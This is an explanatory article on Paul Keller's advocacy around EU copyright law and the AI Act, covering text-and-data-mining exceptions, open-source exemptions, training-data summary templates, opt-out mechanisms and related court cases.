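# Paul Keller on open AI commons, training-data transparency and the EU AI Act

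## Paul Keller's career and the EU rules he works on

Paul Keller (born 1974) is a political scientist and copyright campaigner. He co-founded Open Future, a European think tank in Amsterdam, and directs its policy work. He works on the terms under which companies may train artificial intelligence (AI) on the text, images and other material that people have put online. Keller argues that this material is a kind of commons and that the law should treat it as one. He wants authors to have a workable way to keep their work out of AI training, and developers to tell the public what they trained on. He also argues that providers of openly licensed models should have lighter duties than other providers, and that companies that earn money from AI should pay a levy to help maintain the information they depend on.

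Two EU laws are the legal background to that argument. The 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market (the CDSM Directive) governs when anyone may copy protected works to analyse them by computer, which is known as text and data mining. The 2024 AI Act puts duties on companies that bring AI models to the European market. Keller lobbied on the directive years before ChatGPT made the mining clauses the subject of a dispute about AI.

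### From open licences to AI policy

Keller's early work was in open licensing. According to his Open Future staff biography, *Paul Keller*, he ran the public research programme at Waag in Amsterdam before joining the think tank Kennisland in 2007. In 2005 he had founded the Dutch branch of Creative Commons, whose standard licences let authors permit reuse of their work in advance. Kennisland was also the Dutch affiliate of Creative Commons, according to Creative Commons' *Posts by Paul Keller*, so the two jobs overlapped. He co-directed Kennisland for ten years, according to Social Europe's *Paul Keller*, and sat on the board of Creative Commons from 2013 to 2018.

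The sources differ slightly on his role in the Dutch branch. According to Open Future's biography, he founded it in 2005 and led it until 2018. IViR's *P. Keller*, a profile from the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law, describes him as "one of the founders" and as project lead only from 2007. Perhaps he became project lead when he moved to Kennisland, which would make both accounts right.

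Part of that job was to broker agreements between Creative Commons and collective management organisations, which collect money for the use of works and pass it on to rightholders. Any scheme of collective payment for AI training would also have to take these organisations into account. From 2009 to 2015 he also helped design the licensing rules of Europeana, which brings together digitised collections from European museums, libraries and archives.

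In 2009 Keller co-founded Communia, an association that defends the public domain (works that copyright no longer covers, or never did), and he is still its president. Between 2015 and 2019 he directed Communia's and Europeana's advocacy on the CDSM Directive. Five committees of the European Parliament were involved in the directive, and the legal affairs committee voted on a compromise version on 20 June 2018. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The New Copyright Directive* (2019), negotiations between the EU institutions ended on 13 February 2019, and the Parliament approved the result on 26 March.

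Open Future, his own organisation, credits him with a large part in improving several of the directive's provisions, such as those on the public domain, works no longer for sale, and online platforms. Its examples do not include text and data mining, the part of the directive now central to his AI work.

Keller then founded Open Future with Alek Tarkowski, a Polish sociologist and another co-founder of Communia. In *About me*, Tarkowski dates the founding to 2020 and describes Open Future as a think tank for the open movement, the people and organisations that work for free access to knowledge, culture and software. Tarkowski is its strategy director. The two had already written the *Vision for a Shared Digital Europe* with Sophie Bloemen, and in a joint essay for Social Europe they argued that the EU should help build a European digital public sphere as well as restrain the Californian companies.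 Both texts are joint work, so neither is evidence of what Keller thinks on his own.

IViR, an institute at the University of Amsterdam, currently lists him as a research fellow. His older profile there describes his research as being on the advocacy strategies of open-movement organisations and doesn't mention Open Future. The institute's list of his publications is a better guide to his current work. It includes his reading of the AI Act's copyright clauses from December 2023, days after the political deal on the Act, and his notes from July 2024 on a German court hearing about LAION, a non-profit that compiles training data. In October 2025 he published an article on Article 3 of the CDSM Directive as a legal basis for public AI, which is AI with public funding and open governance.

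### Who may mine what: Articles 3 and 4 of the directive

Computers copy what they analyse, and copyright restricts copying, so anyone who mines protected works needs either the rightholders' permission or a legal exception. Anyone may mine bare facts. Article 2(2) of the CDSM Directive (*Directive (EU) 2019/790*, 2019) defines text and data mining (TDM) as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. The definition does not mention AI, and lawyers still dispute whether training a generative model counts as mining.

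If a small company in Rotterdam wants to train a language model (an AI model that produces text) on web pages, which exception can it use?

It cannot use Article 3, which is for research organisations and cultural heritage institutions that mine for scientific research. A research organisation's primary goal must be research, or teaching combined with research. It must also be non-profit, put all its profits back into research, or serve a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. Heritage institutions are publicly accessible libraries and museums, archives, and film or audio collections. Both groups need lawful access to what they mine, which includes anything freely available online. They may keep their copies in secure storage, for instance so that others can verify the results.

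Article 3 is strong because rightholders cannot opt out of it. Article 7(1) makes any contract term that contradicts it unenforceable. White and Bogataj Jančič also stress in *Articles 3-4*, a guide that presents the views of Communia and the library association LIBER, that neither a contract nor a technical lock can stop researchers from keeping what they have mined. Rightholders may still take proportionate measures to protect the security of their servers.

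The Rotterdam company has to rely on Article 4, which lets anyone mine a work for any purpose if they have lawful access to it and the rightholder has not opted out by expressly reserving the right to mine it. For content publicly available online, Article 4(3) gives "machine-readable means" as its example of an appropriate way to opt out. Under the stricter Recital 18, part of the directive's explanatory preamble, only machine-readable means are appropriate for such content, and these include metadata and a website's terms and conditions. The company may keep its copies only as long as the mining requires.

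The company may therefore copy an openly accessible blog with no reservation, but it needs a licence to copy a newspaper site with a valid machine-readable opt-out. If an article is behind a paywall and the company has no subscription, it lacks lawful access, whether or not the publisher has opted out. If it does subscribe, the publisher can forbid mining in the contract, because Article 7(1) makes contract terms unenforceable when they contradict Article 3, but not when they contradict Article 4. The same clause in a university's subscription would not stop the university's researchers from mining the articles.

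The company could instead work through a university, within limits. Under recital 11, research organisations may rely on Article 3 in public-private partnerships and use a private partner's tools. But an organisation does not qualify if a company with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to its results.

Under recital 17 of the directive, member states should not compensate rightholders for uses "under the text and data mining exceptions". The plural is odd, because the recital's reason is that harm will be minimal when only research bodies benefit, and that applies only to Article 3.

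All of this applies to the company through Dutch law. A directive binds member states, and they had until 7 June 2021 to write this one into their national laws, according to legalblog.ie's *IP Digital Single Market [EU]*.

### What Article 53 of the AI Act requires

The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state, but it takes effect later in a model's life than copyright law does. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development until the provider puts the model on the market or into service. Article 2(6) also excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research. So while the Rotterdam company is still collecting pages and training its model, it must follow copyright law but not yet Article 53. The Article 53 duties begin when the company first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, which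 can include offering it as a free download.

Article 53 covers general-purpose AI models (GPAI models), which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other firms can build into many products. A model that only sorts invoices would fall outside. Suppose the Rotterdam model writes, translates and answers questions well enough to qualify. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act, then gives the company four duties under Article 53(1):

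- Under point (a), it must write technical documentation and keep it up to date. This covers how it trained and tested the model and how the model scored in evaluations. The readers are the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models, and national authorities, and they get it only on request.
- Point (b) concerns firms that want to build the model into their own products. They must receive enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own obligations under the Act. The company may protect its trade secrets.
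- Point (c) requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, the company must identify and respect opt-outs under Article 4(3) of the CDSM Directive, using "state-of-the-art technologies" among other means.
- Under point (d), it must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office. The wording covers all training content, whether or not copyright protects it.

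Only point (d) expressly requires publication. Point (c) requires the company to have a copyright policy, but not to make it public. The policy also doesn't settle whether a particular copy was lawful. If the company has a sound policy and its crawler still misses a valid opt-out, the newspaper can have a copyright claim even though the company met its duty under the AI Act. Points (c) and (d) apply only from release, but the company has to prepare for them much earlier, because it would struggle to summarise pages it hadn't logged.

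A provider may show that it complies by relying on the Code of Practice, a voluntary EU code with a chapter on copyright. A provider that does not sign the code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

Under the open-source exemption in Article 53(2), points (a) and (b) do not apply to a provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence allowing anyone to access, use, modify and distribute it. To qualify, the provider must also publish the model's parameters, including the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and information on its architecture and use. It does not have to publish the training data. The copyright policy and the summary remain compulsory, so for an open model the summary may be the only account of the training material that the law requires anyone to publish.

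The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so their providers owe all four duties even if the weights are open. Article 51 applies that label to models with "high impact capabilities", which it presumes when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model poses no such risk. Article 55 adds further duties for models with systemic risk, including adversarial testing and the reporting of serious incidents. The Rotterdam company is unlikely to come near the threshold.

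| What the company does with its model | (a) Documentation for regulators | (b) Information for product builders | (c) Copyright policy | (d) Public summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains and tests it in-house | No | No | No | No |
| Sells access and keeps the weights secret | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Releases it on the terms of Article 53(2) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Releases it on those terms, but with systemic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

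### When the duties and the fines began

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the duties for GPAI models have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to fine providers on 2 August 2026.

The Rotterdam company's obligations therefore depend on when it releases each model. If it released a first model in spring 2025, it has until August 2027 to publish a summary. A second model released in October 2025 would have needed one immediately, although the Commission could not yet fine the company. A model released today also needs a summary immediately, and the Commission can now fine the company if it doesn't publish one.

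A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not change these dates. The Official Journal published it on 24 July 2026, nine days before the enforcement powers began. It delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to another law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The official text, EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), does not amend Article 53, the fines in Article 101 or the 2027 deadline for older models. In the chapter on GPAI models, it changes only Article 56(6), removing the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity across the EU. Providers can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

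The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and order corrective measures, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's client alert. It can also fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it is €15 million for any provider with turnover below €500 million. If the Rotterdam company turns over €2 million a year, its maximum fine is more than seven times its turnover. Fines must be proportionate, so one that large is improbable. Still, the Omnibus capped certain other fines under the Act at the lower of the two figures for somewhat larger firms, the "small mid-caps", but did not extend that cap to fines on GPAI providers.

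## Open-source exemptions and training-data summaries under the AI Act

Before Article 53 existed, Keller was already arguing about what the law should require of open-model developers. The European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, adopted in June 2023, set requirements in Article 28b for "foundation models", the large pre-trained models that the final Act calls GPAI models. Open Future, Creative Commons, GitHub, LAION, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and the non-profit lab EleutherAI feared that these requirements would shut out developers who share their work freely. They published a joint paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, which Keller introduced in an Open Future post of the same title (2023).

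### Stacked duties instead of an exemption

The coalition complained that Parliament had written Article 28b for companies with money and staff. A quality management system, for instance, requires a finished product and employees who know the law. Volunteers who train models on borrowed computers can't log the energy use, because only the computers' owner can measure it. Providers would also have had to keep documentation for ten years, but EleutherAI spent almost its first three years as a volunteer group with no legal entity that could do so.

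Keller proposed what he called a "stacking" of requirements. Basic duties on transparency, data governance, technical documentation and risk assessment would apply to every foundation model put into service or made available on the market. Heavier duties would apply only to models made available on the market, which under the Act means supplied in the course of a commercial activity. A volunteer group running its model as a free public service would have only the basic duties, while a company selling access to the same model would have both. The joint paper went slightly further than Keller's summary of it by also applying the heavier duties to non-commercial models above a threshold that the AI Office would set.

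Keller stressed that the paper "explicitly does not propose a full-fledged exemption" for open foundation models. That is true of its layered obligations, but another recommendation weakens the claim. The coalition also wanted the Act to state that posting open-source components in a public repository does not count as putting them into service or placing them on the market. If a model is such a component, a group that only uploads its weights would have no obligations, not even those in the bottom layer.

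### The "Frankenstein" exemption

The EU institutions reached their political deal in December 2023. Within a week Keller had analysed a leaked version of it in Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023). He found much of what the coalition had wanted. All GPAI models had basic duties, a smaller group had heavier ones, and research before release fell outside the rules. (The heavier duties depended on systemic risk, where the coalition had wanted commercial use to be the main trigger.)

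But the negotiators had also added an exemption for open-source models, which Keller thought was harmful. It released them from documentation duties that any well-run open project fulfils anyway, so it spared honest developers little work while giving companies with something to hide a reason to choose an open licence. He wrote that open models could therefore "get away with being less transparent" than proprietary ones. He wanted to limit the exemption to AI systems, meaning finished applications such as ChatGPT, and to base model providers' obligations on the tiers alone.

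Open-washing is when a company calls a model open while withholding much of what others would need to study or rebuild it. Keller noted that practitioners had not agreed on what "open source AI" means, which leaves companies room to apply the label to restricted models. He did credit the legislators with "some definitional clarity", because they asked for more than an open licence. The August 2026 policy paper *Europe and Open Source AI* still calls the definition "unsettled". It recommends that the EU use the definition from the Open Source Initiative, a standards body for open licences, as a minimum condition for funding.

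Keller's first reading still fits the adopted text well. The leaked clause first exempted open models from the whole regulation, then listed the duties that still applied. Article 53(2) instead lists the duties it removes, but it has the effect he described. The adopted wording also specifies what the licence must permit, which the clause he quoted did not. The legislators did not adopt his proposed fix, so the exemption for models stayed.

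### Two test cases

Suppose the Rotterdam company from the previous section releases its weights under a permissive licence and describes the architecture and intended use, but discloses nothing about its training data. It qualifies for the open-source exemption, so neither documentation duty applies. Other firms lose information as a result, because they can test the open weights but can't work out from them what the company trained on. However, neither document would have been public. Keller's claim that open models can be less transparent is therefore right for regulators and product builders, but weaker for everyone else, who can at least examine the weights.

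Another developer might publish far more about its data than the Rotterdam company but restrict what people may do with the model. BLOOM, a multilingual language model that more than 1,200 researchers helped to build, is the coalition's example of open collaboration. Its makers published a search engine for its training data, but they chose a "responsible AI" licence, a type that the Mozilla Foundation's *Openness & AI* treats as carrying use restrictions. Mozilla argued that if legislators wanted to exempt such releases, they should do so explicitly, without stretching the meaning of open source. Article 53(2) contains no such explicit exemption. A company could argue that a licence with a few forbidden uses still "allows" use, but on a plain reading a new model on BLOOM's terms falls outside the exemption, while the Rotterdam company's undocumented model falls inside it. The exemption favours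 permissive licences and is a poor guide to how much a developer has disclosed.

Parts of the industry wanted a broader exemption. Stability AI, an image-model company, objected in *Grassroots innovation in open models* that Parliament's draft excluded models from its open-source exemption and took a "one size fits all" approach. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* warned that the Act might treat upstream projects as if they were commercial products. The best argument on this side is that the duty should fall on a firm that builds an open model into, for example, a medical product, because the firm knows the use, earns the revenue and can hire a compliance officer, while the volunteers upstream can do none of this. The coalition pointed out that other EU proposals of the time, on product liability and cyber resilience, likewise put the burden on the manufacturer.

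That works for duties about a particular use, but less well for information that only the original developer has. The clearest example is what went into the training data. The legislators seem to have accepted this, because developers of open models must still publish a summary of that data.

### A blueprint for the summary

Open Future and Mozilla published a proposal for the summary template in June 2024, a year before the official template came out. Zuzanna Warso of Open Future was the lead author, and Maximilian Gahntz of Mozilla and Keller contributed, so the proposal is only partly evidence of Keller's views.

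Parliament added the duty after lobbying by authors and other rightholders. But recital 107 of the Act refers to "parties with legitimate interests, including copyright holders", and Warso, Gahntz and Keller (2024) argue in *Sufficiently detailed* that the word "including" means the summary should serve other people too. An author needs the summary to check whether a developer had lawful access to a work and respected an opt-out. Someone whose personal data is in the training set needs to know that before asking for its deletion. They add that this applies even if the model never repeats the data, because under European human rights case law merely storing data about a person's private life interferes with their privacy. Researchers need to trace harmful behaviour to its source, and people who suspect discrimination need to know whose language and culture the data left out. The brief also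 names consumers, children and smaller competitors, and says the competitors could learn where to license good data.

The last of these interests is awkward for the proposal. If information about data sources helps a start-up catch up, it has commercial value, which a company must show to claim a trade secret.

The first blueprint had four parts: general information, data sources and data sets, diversity, and processing. A data source is where material came from, such as a web crawl or a licence with a publisher. A data set is the filtered collection that a developer makes from it. The blueprint had separate lists for sources and data sets. Suppose a developer reported three sources (a crawl, licensed books and user chats) and three data sets (A, B and C). A novelist reading the summary could not tell whether data set B, perhaps 40 percent of the total, contained the licensed books or pages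 scraped from pirate sites.

After feedback and an expert workshop, the three published version 2.0 in September 2024. Warso, Keller and Gahntz (2024) explained in *Sufficiently detailed summary* that the main change was to tie sources to data sets. The *Blueprint of the template for the summary of content* (2024) would have a developer list every data set with its share of the total and state where the material in each one came from, including the parts of a composite set. The developer would also report dates and opt-out measures for each source. The new version dropped a field on ethical review and added "where feasible" to some of the harder requests, such as estimates of linguistic diversity.

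Industry's main objection was trade secrecy. The CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, wanted providers' secrets safeguarded "at all costs". Warso and Gahntz, writing without Keller, replied in Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024). They proposed first checking whether each piece of information is a trade secret at all. Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, it must be secret, have commercial value because it is secret, and be something the company has taken reasonable steps to protect. A data set that anyone can download from Hugging Face is not secret, so it doesn't qualify. Second, they argued that even a real trade secret may have to be disclosed, because the directive lets EU law require disclosure in the public interest.

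The reply rebuts "at all costs", but it doesn't justify every field in the blueprint. The blueprint requires percentages, and the proportions in which a developer mixed the data sets may not be public even if each data set is. The second step also doesn't show how much the Act requires, because recital 107 itself directs the AI Office to take trade secrets into account.

### What the AI Office adopted

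The European Commission published the AI Office's own template on 24 July 2025 in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), after a consultation that drew more than 430 responses. The template differs from the blueprint on most points that matter to an outsider trying to find a particular work.

| Field | Blueprint 2.0 | AI Office template |
|---|---|---|
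| Total size | Number of works and tokens (chunks of text), gigabytes, number of data sets | One of three ranges for each type of content |
| Public data sets | All, each with its share of the total | Names of "large" ones only, general description of the rest |
| Licensed data | Source, licence and whether it is exclusive | Yes or no, and type of content |
| Other private data | Source and any licence | Names only if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
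| Scraped websites | Weighted list of the top 5 percent or 100,000 domains for each type of content | Top 10 percent of domains by amount of content; a shorter list for small firms |
| Opt-outs | Measures for each source | One general description |
| Personal data | Legal basis and anonymisation | No dedicated field |
| Filtering and labelling | Methods, and their effect on the data | Measures against illegal content |

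The ranges are very wide. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so two developers could tick the same box even if one used ten thousand times as much text as the other. A public data set counts as "large" if it makes up more than 3 percent of all the public data sets used for that type of content.

Warso alone wrote Open Future's assessment, *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025). She credited the joint work with influencing the list of legitimate interests, the coverage of every training stage and the categories of data. The official notice matches the blueprint on all three, but with so many respondents it is hard to say whose arguments influenced it. Warso complained that the AI Office had "watered down" the detail and blamed industry lobbying, whereas the Commission describes a careful balance with trade secrets.

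Her best example is the list of scraped websites. The official 10 percent is higher than the blueprint's 5 percent, but the blueprint provided for a separate list for each type of content, while the official wording, "in a representative manner across all modalities", could permit a single combined list. If a developer trained mostly on text, the sites that supplied its images might not appear. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* also reported uncertainty about the scope of this field.

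Even a correctly completed list would leave gaps. The template covers domains, so a photographer who posts on a large platform would find the platform's name but nothing about the photographs. The owner of a small site outside the top 10 percent can ask the provider whether it used the site, but the Commission only recommends that providers answer. A firm that modifies someone else's model reports only the data it added, so anyone who wants to know about the rest needs a summary from the original developer, which may not exist.

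### What providers have published

In December 2025, four months after the duty to publish training-data summaries began, the largest companies had published almost nothing. For Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), Warso and Keller looked at new models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral and found about a paragraph on training data for each. All three companies had signed the Code of Practice. Warso and Keller suspected that the providers were waiting for someone else to go first, since fines were still eight months away. They also guessed that the companies did not want to reveal how similar their data is. If everyone trains on nearly all the public material they can get, their lists of top domains should be almost identical.

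Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz published the first systematic assessment, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, in February 2026. They searched for summaries in January and found four, plus a Microsoft document that resembled one, but none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They broke the template into 242 checks and scored each applicable one 0, 0.5 or 1, giving more weight to important fields. They averaged the results into separate scores for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether people can find, understand and act on it).

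| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash, Poland | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

These results show that small developers can fill in the template properly, which counts against the claim that disclosure is too much for them. They don't show how well the template works in the hard cases. Bria trained only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data, so a high score was easy to get. Bielik, which did have crawled websites to report, scored 51 percent for usefulness in that section. One person did the scoring and another checked it, with no recorded disagreement. Mozilla paid for the work, and Gahntz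 co-wrote the blueprint. The scoring also treats optional fields as compulsory, so a poor grade does not by itself prove a breach.

The number of summaries grew as the start of enforcement approached. By 7 August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, had found 39 and thought another 20 were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). The lab gave most of them a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Many providers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which edition they had used. No provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template has a field for them, so Warso and Keller's prediction of near-identical lists remained untested. The European Commission promises in its *General FAQ* that summaries will help rightholders judge whether developers met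 the conditions for lawful mining, but a newspaper can hardly judge this if it can't find out whether a company crawled its site.

By early December, the number of summaries in the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* tracker had doubled to 80, of which the lab had graded 64. It listed another 46 models without a summary. Of the graded summaries, 27 had a D+ or worse for usefulness, including every one from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The grades also bear out Keller's 2023 warning about open licences, since some companies that publish their models' weights disclose little about their training data. Apertus and the models of the French company Pleias got the highest grades, with A or A+ on both measures. But DeepSeek-V4, from a Chinese company known for releasing its weights, got D+ on both, and the lab could find no summary for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model.

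The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, told Euractiv that the requests covered copyright as well as safety and cybersecurity (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The AI Office can order a provider to complete missing fields in its training-data summary, but it will not check whether a model used a particular work. Warso and Keller had conceded in December 2025 that even proper summaries might not tell individuals enough to exercise their rights. They suggested that regulators should also look at how to share the value that AI companies draw from public information. Keller later based his case for a levy on this idea.

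## Opting out of AI training in law and in technical standards

A training-data summary can at best show authors which websites a developer has already used. To keep a work out of the next model, they have to opt out under Article 4 of the CDSM Directive. Keller has defended this arrangement since 2023. He argues that training an AI model is text and data mining, and that Article 4 therefore permits it unless the rightholder has opted out. He also thinks this is fair, because rightholders who want control can have it, while the many works whose rights nobody manages stay open to analysis.

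### Is training a form of mining?

Keller and Warso (2023), in *Defining best practices for opting out of ML training*, based the first premise on the directive's definition of TDM. The definition mentions correlations, and machine learning relies on correlations between features of the works in the training data. They assumed that the exceptions cover every copy a developer makes, from compiling the data set to loading it into memory, and that the finished model contains no copies. They knew that models sometimes memorise works, but regarded this as limited to "edge cases".

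One objection is that the EU did not write the exception for generative AI, since it adopted the directive in 2019, three years before image and text generators became popular. Keller replied in his *Response Submitted to Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), addressed to the British government, that the definition of text and data mining is technology-neutral. In *Considerations for opt-out compliance policies by AI model developers* (2024), he also pointed to the AI Act's duty to respect opt-outs, which would make little sense if Article 4 did not apply to training. That duty is good evidence that legislators in 2024 believed Article 4 covered training, but weaker evidence that they intended this in 2019.

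The three-step test is a harder problem for Keller. It requires that a copyright exception be confined to special cases, not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work and not unreasonably prejudice the rightholder. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law*, a doctrinal analysis, concludes that applying the TDM exception to generative uses is incompatible with the test. It gives weight to the possibility that a model's output will replace the originals. A broad definition of mining doesn't address that concern. Keller's best reply is that authors who fear replacement can refuse through the opt-out, but that works only if they can use it.

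### Who can use an opt-out, and what it costs

Keller and Warso conceded that up to a year and a half could pass between choosing the data and releasing the model, so the developers behind the 2022 breakthrough had picked their data in early 2021, when few creators, if any, knew what was coming. Opting out later doesn't change what those models were trained on. In his UK response, Keller wrote that an opt-out should keep a work out of new training runs but shouldn't oblige a developer to make an existing model "unlearn" it, which he considers technically infeasible.

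Early numbers also suggest that individuals rarely opted out themselves. Spawning, a company that built opt-out tools for artists, announced 80 million opt-outs in March 2023, of which 40,000, or one in 2,000, came from individual creators. In Open Future's *Stakeholder's consultation and call for expression of interest* (2026), his answer to a European Commission survey, Keller reported that Spawning's registry was no longer publicly accessible by January 2026.

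Keller wants better opt-out tools, but he thinks a rule requiring permission would be worse than an opt-out rule. If every act of mining needed a licence, routine data processing would too, including a journalist's analysis of a pile of documents. Copyright lasts so long and arises so easily that nobody manages most works online, so there would often be no one to ask. Keller adds that an opt-out rule leaves rightholders who want to exercise their rights no worse off than a permission rule would. That is plausible for a publisher with a legal department, but an illustrator who has never heard of opt-outs is worse off, because a permission rule would protect her without her doing anything.

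Other critics think opt-outs restrict too much. De Champris (2026), in *Copyright & AI*, a blog post for the technology trade association CCIA, warned that mandating flawed opt-out protocols would fragment the web and raise compliance costs. Noble (2026), in *The Free And Open Web Is Under Attack At The IETF*, stressed that journalists, researchers and the Internet Archive also depend on automated access. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, wrote that online information has already become measurably less open and that the most valuable material is the most likely to disappear. But they also mentioned lawsuits, licences and outright blocking, so the decline can't be attributed to Article 4 alone. Keller's answer to these critics is a few common standards, which would cut costs, and narrower opt-outs, which would let a site refuse AI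 training without refusing other uses.

### What the Munich court decided about memorisation

GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI because simple prompts could make ChatGPT reproduce song lyrics. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that lyrics memorised in a model are copies in the legal sense, and that the text and data mining (TDM) exceptions do not cover them.

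Two days later, in Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), Keller argued that the judgment allows developers to train on lawfully accessible works whose owners have not opted out, provided that the model doesn't memorise them. Many people instead took the judgment as a defeat for AI developers, and some as proof that the exceptions don't enable training. Keller found the reasoning coherent and in line with the view he had held since he first wrote on the subject. But the legality of training could now depend on memorisation, which he and Warso had set aside as an edge case in 2023.

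Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (2025), a summary for a legal newsletter, differs from Keller's reading of the judgment. It says that the exception covers the copies made while compiling training data, but not the training of the model itself. A passage that Keller translated supports his conditional reading, because the court excluded training "if memorization of training data cannot be prevented using state-of-the-art technology". Under that condition, if no developer can prevent memorisation, the exception protects no one who trains on protected works. Keller doubted that developers could prove to a lawyer's satisfaction that a model had memorised nothing, and he proposed a minimum threshold so that a fifteen-word fragment would not disqualify a whole model. Frosio (2025), in *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, rejected the premise that memorisation is reproduction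 and argued that the court had misunderstood machine learning.

The court did not decide what counts as a valid opt-out. OpenAI said its data sets respected robots.txt, the file that lists which pages of a website crawlers should avoid, but this became irrelevant once the judges found copies in the model. Keller thought several passages suggested a broad view of "machine-readable" that goes beyond formal technical standards, and he saw the same trend in a German judgment on LAION and a Danish case. He blamed the AI companies, which had failed to agree on a standard and now faced greater legal risk in court.

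The same Munich chamber has since applied its reasoning to music. According to Conventus Law, the court held the music generator Suno liable over six compositions, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Suno can appeal.

### Like Company v Google

The first generative AI case at the EU's Court of Justice began when Google's chatbot summarised a Hungarian news article at a user's request. The article reported that the singer Kozsó still wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Its publisher, Like Company, sued, and the Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice four questions, two of them about training.

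Keller objected to those two in *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* (2025). The article appeared on 21 July 2023, and the alleged infringements started at about the same time. Training a large model takes months, so the chatbot had almost certainly not been trained on the article. It had fetched the live page and summarised it, much as Google Translate fetches a page and translates it. Keller wanted the Court to leave any ruling on training to a case that concerned it.

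On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, came to a similar view. According to the Court's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he advised the judges to declare both training questions inadmissible because they are hypothetical, as there is no evidence that Google trained its models on Like Company's articles. He also argued, as Keller had not, that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the press publishers' right covers.

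Szpunar nevertheless answered the questions for completeness. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he argues that training involves copying protected works and that the TDM exception generally permits this. He also finds that the three-step test does not call for a different reading, whereas *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* concludes that it does. This is the best legal support Keller's first two premises have had. But Szpunar warned that his answers to the hypothetical questions would sometimes be "a provisional view only".

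Szpunar proposed that Google may infringe the publisher's right through the chatbot's answers if the chatbot got around a paywall, or if an answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that readers no longer need the original. Anyone would still be free to reuse the facts. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) counted 34 assumptions about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain with companies such as Google, but no competition authority has found that they can. Keller's idea of control has the same weakness, because a right to refuse is worth less to a publisher that can't afford to use it.

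An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the Court, and the judges have only begun to deliberate. No judgment had appeared by 23 November 2026, when Fernández Carballo (2026) discussed the opinion in *Beyond AI News Summaries*. If the judges follow Szpunar's advice in full, they will not address training, and a ruling on Keller's reading of Article 4 will have to wait for another case.

### How an opt-out works

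Even if Keller is right about the law, crawlers must be able to find and interpret the opt-out. His 2024 brief divides the problem into four parts: which works the rightholder wants to withhold, from which uses, by what technical means, and what the developer must then do.

An opt-out signal can apply to a location or to a work. The best-known location signal is robots.txt, which covers a website or parts of it. It takes little effort to set up and crawlers already read it, but only whoever runs the site can change it. To mark a work, a photographer can embed a "do not train" note in the image file, for instance with C2PA, a standard for recording where a file came from. A registry can also list works by a code that software calculates from their content, such as the International Standard Content Code (ISCC). Keller concluded that developers would probably have to support both types, location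 signals mainly for web text and work signals for images, audio and video.

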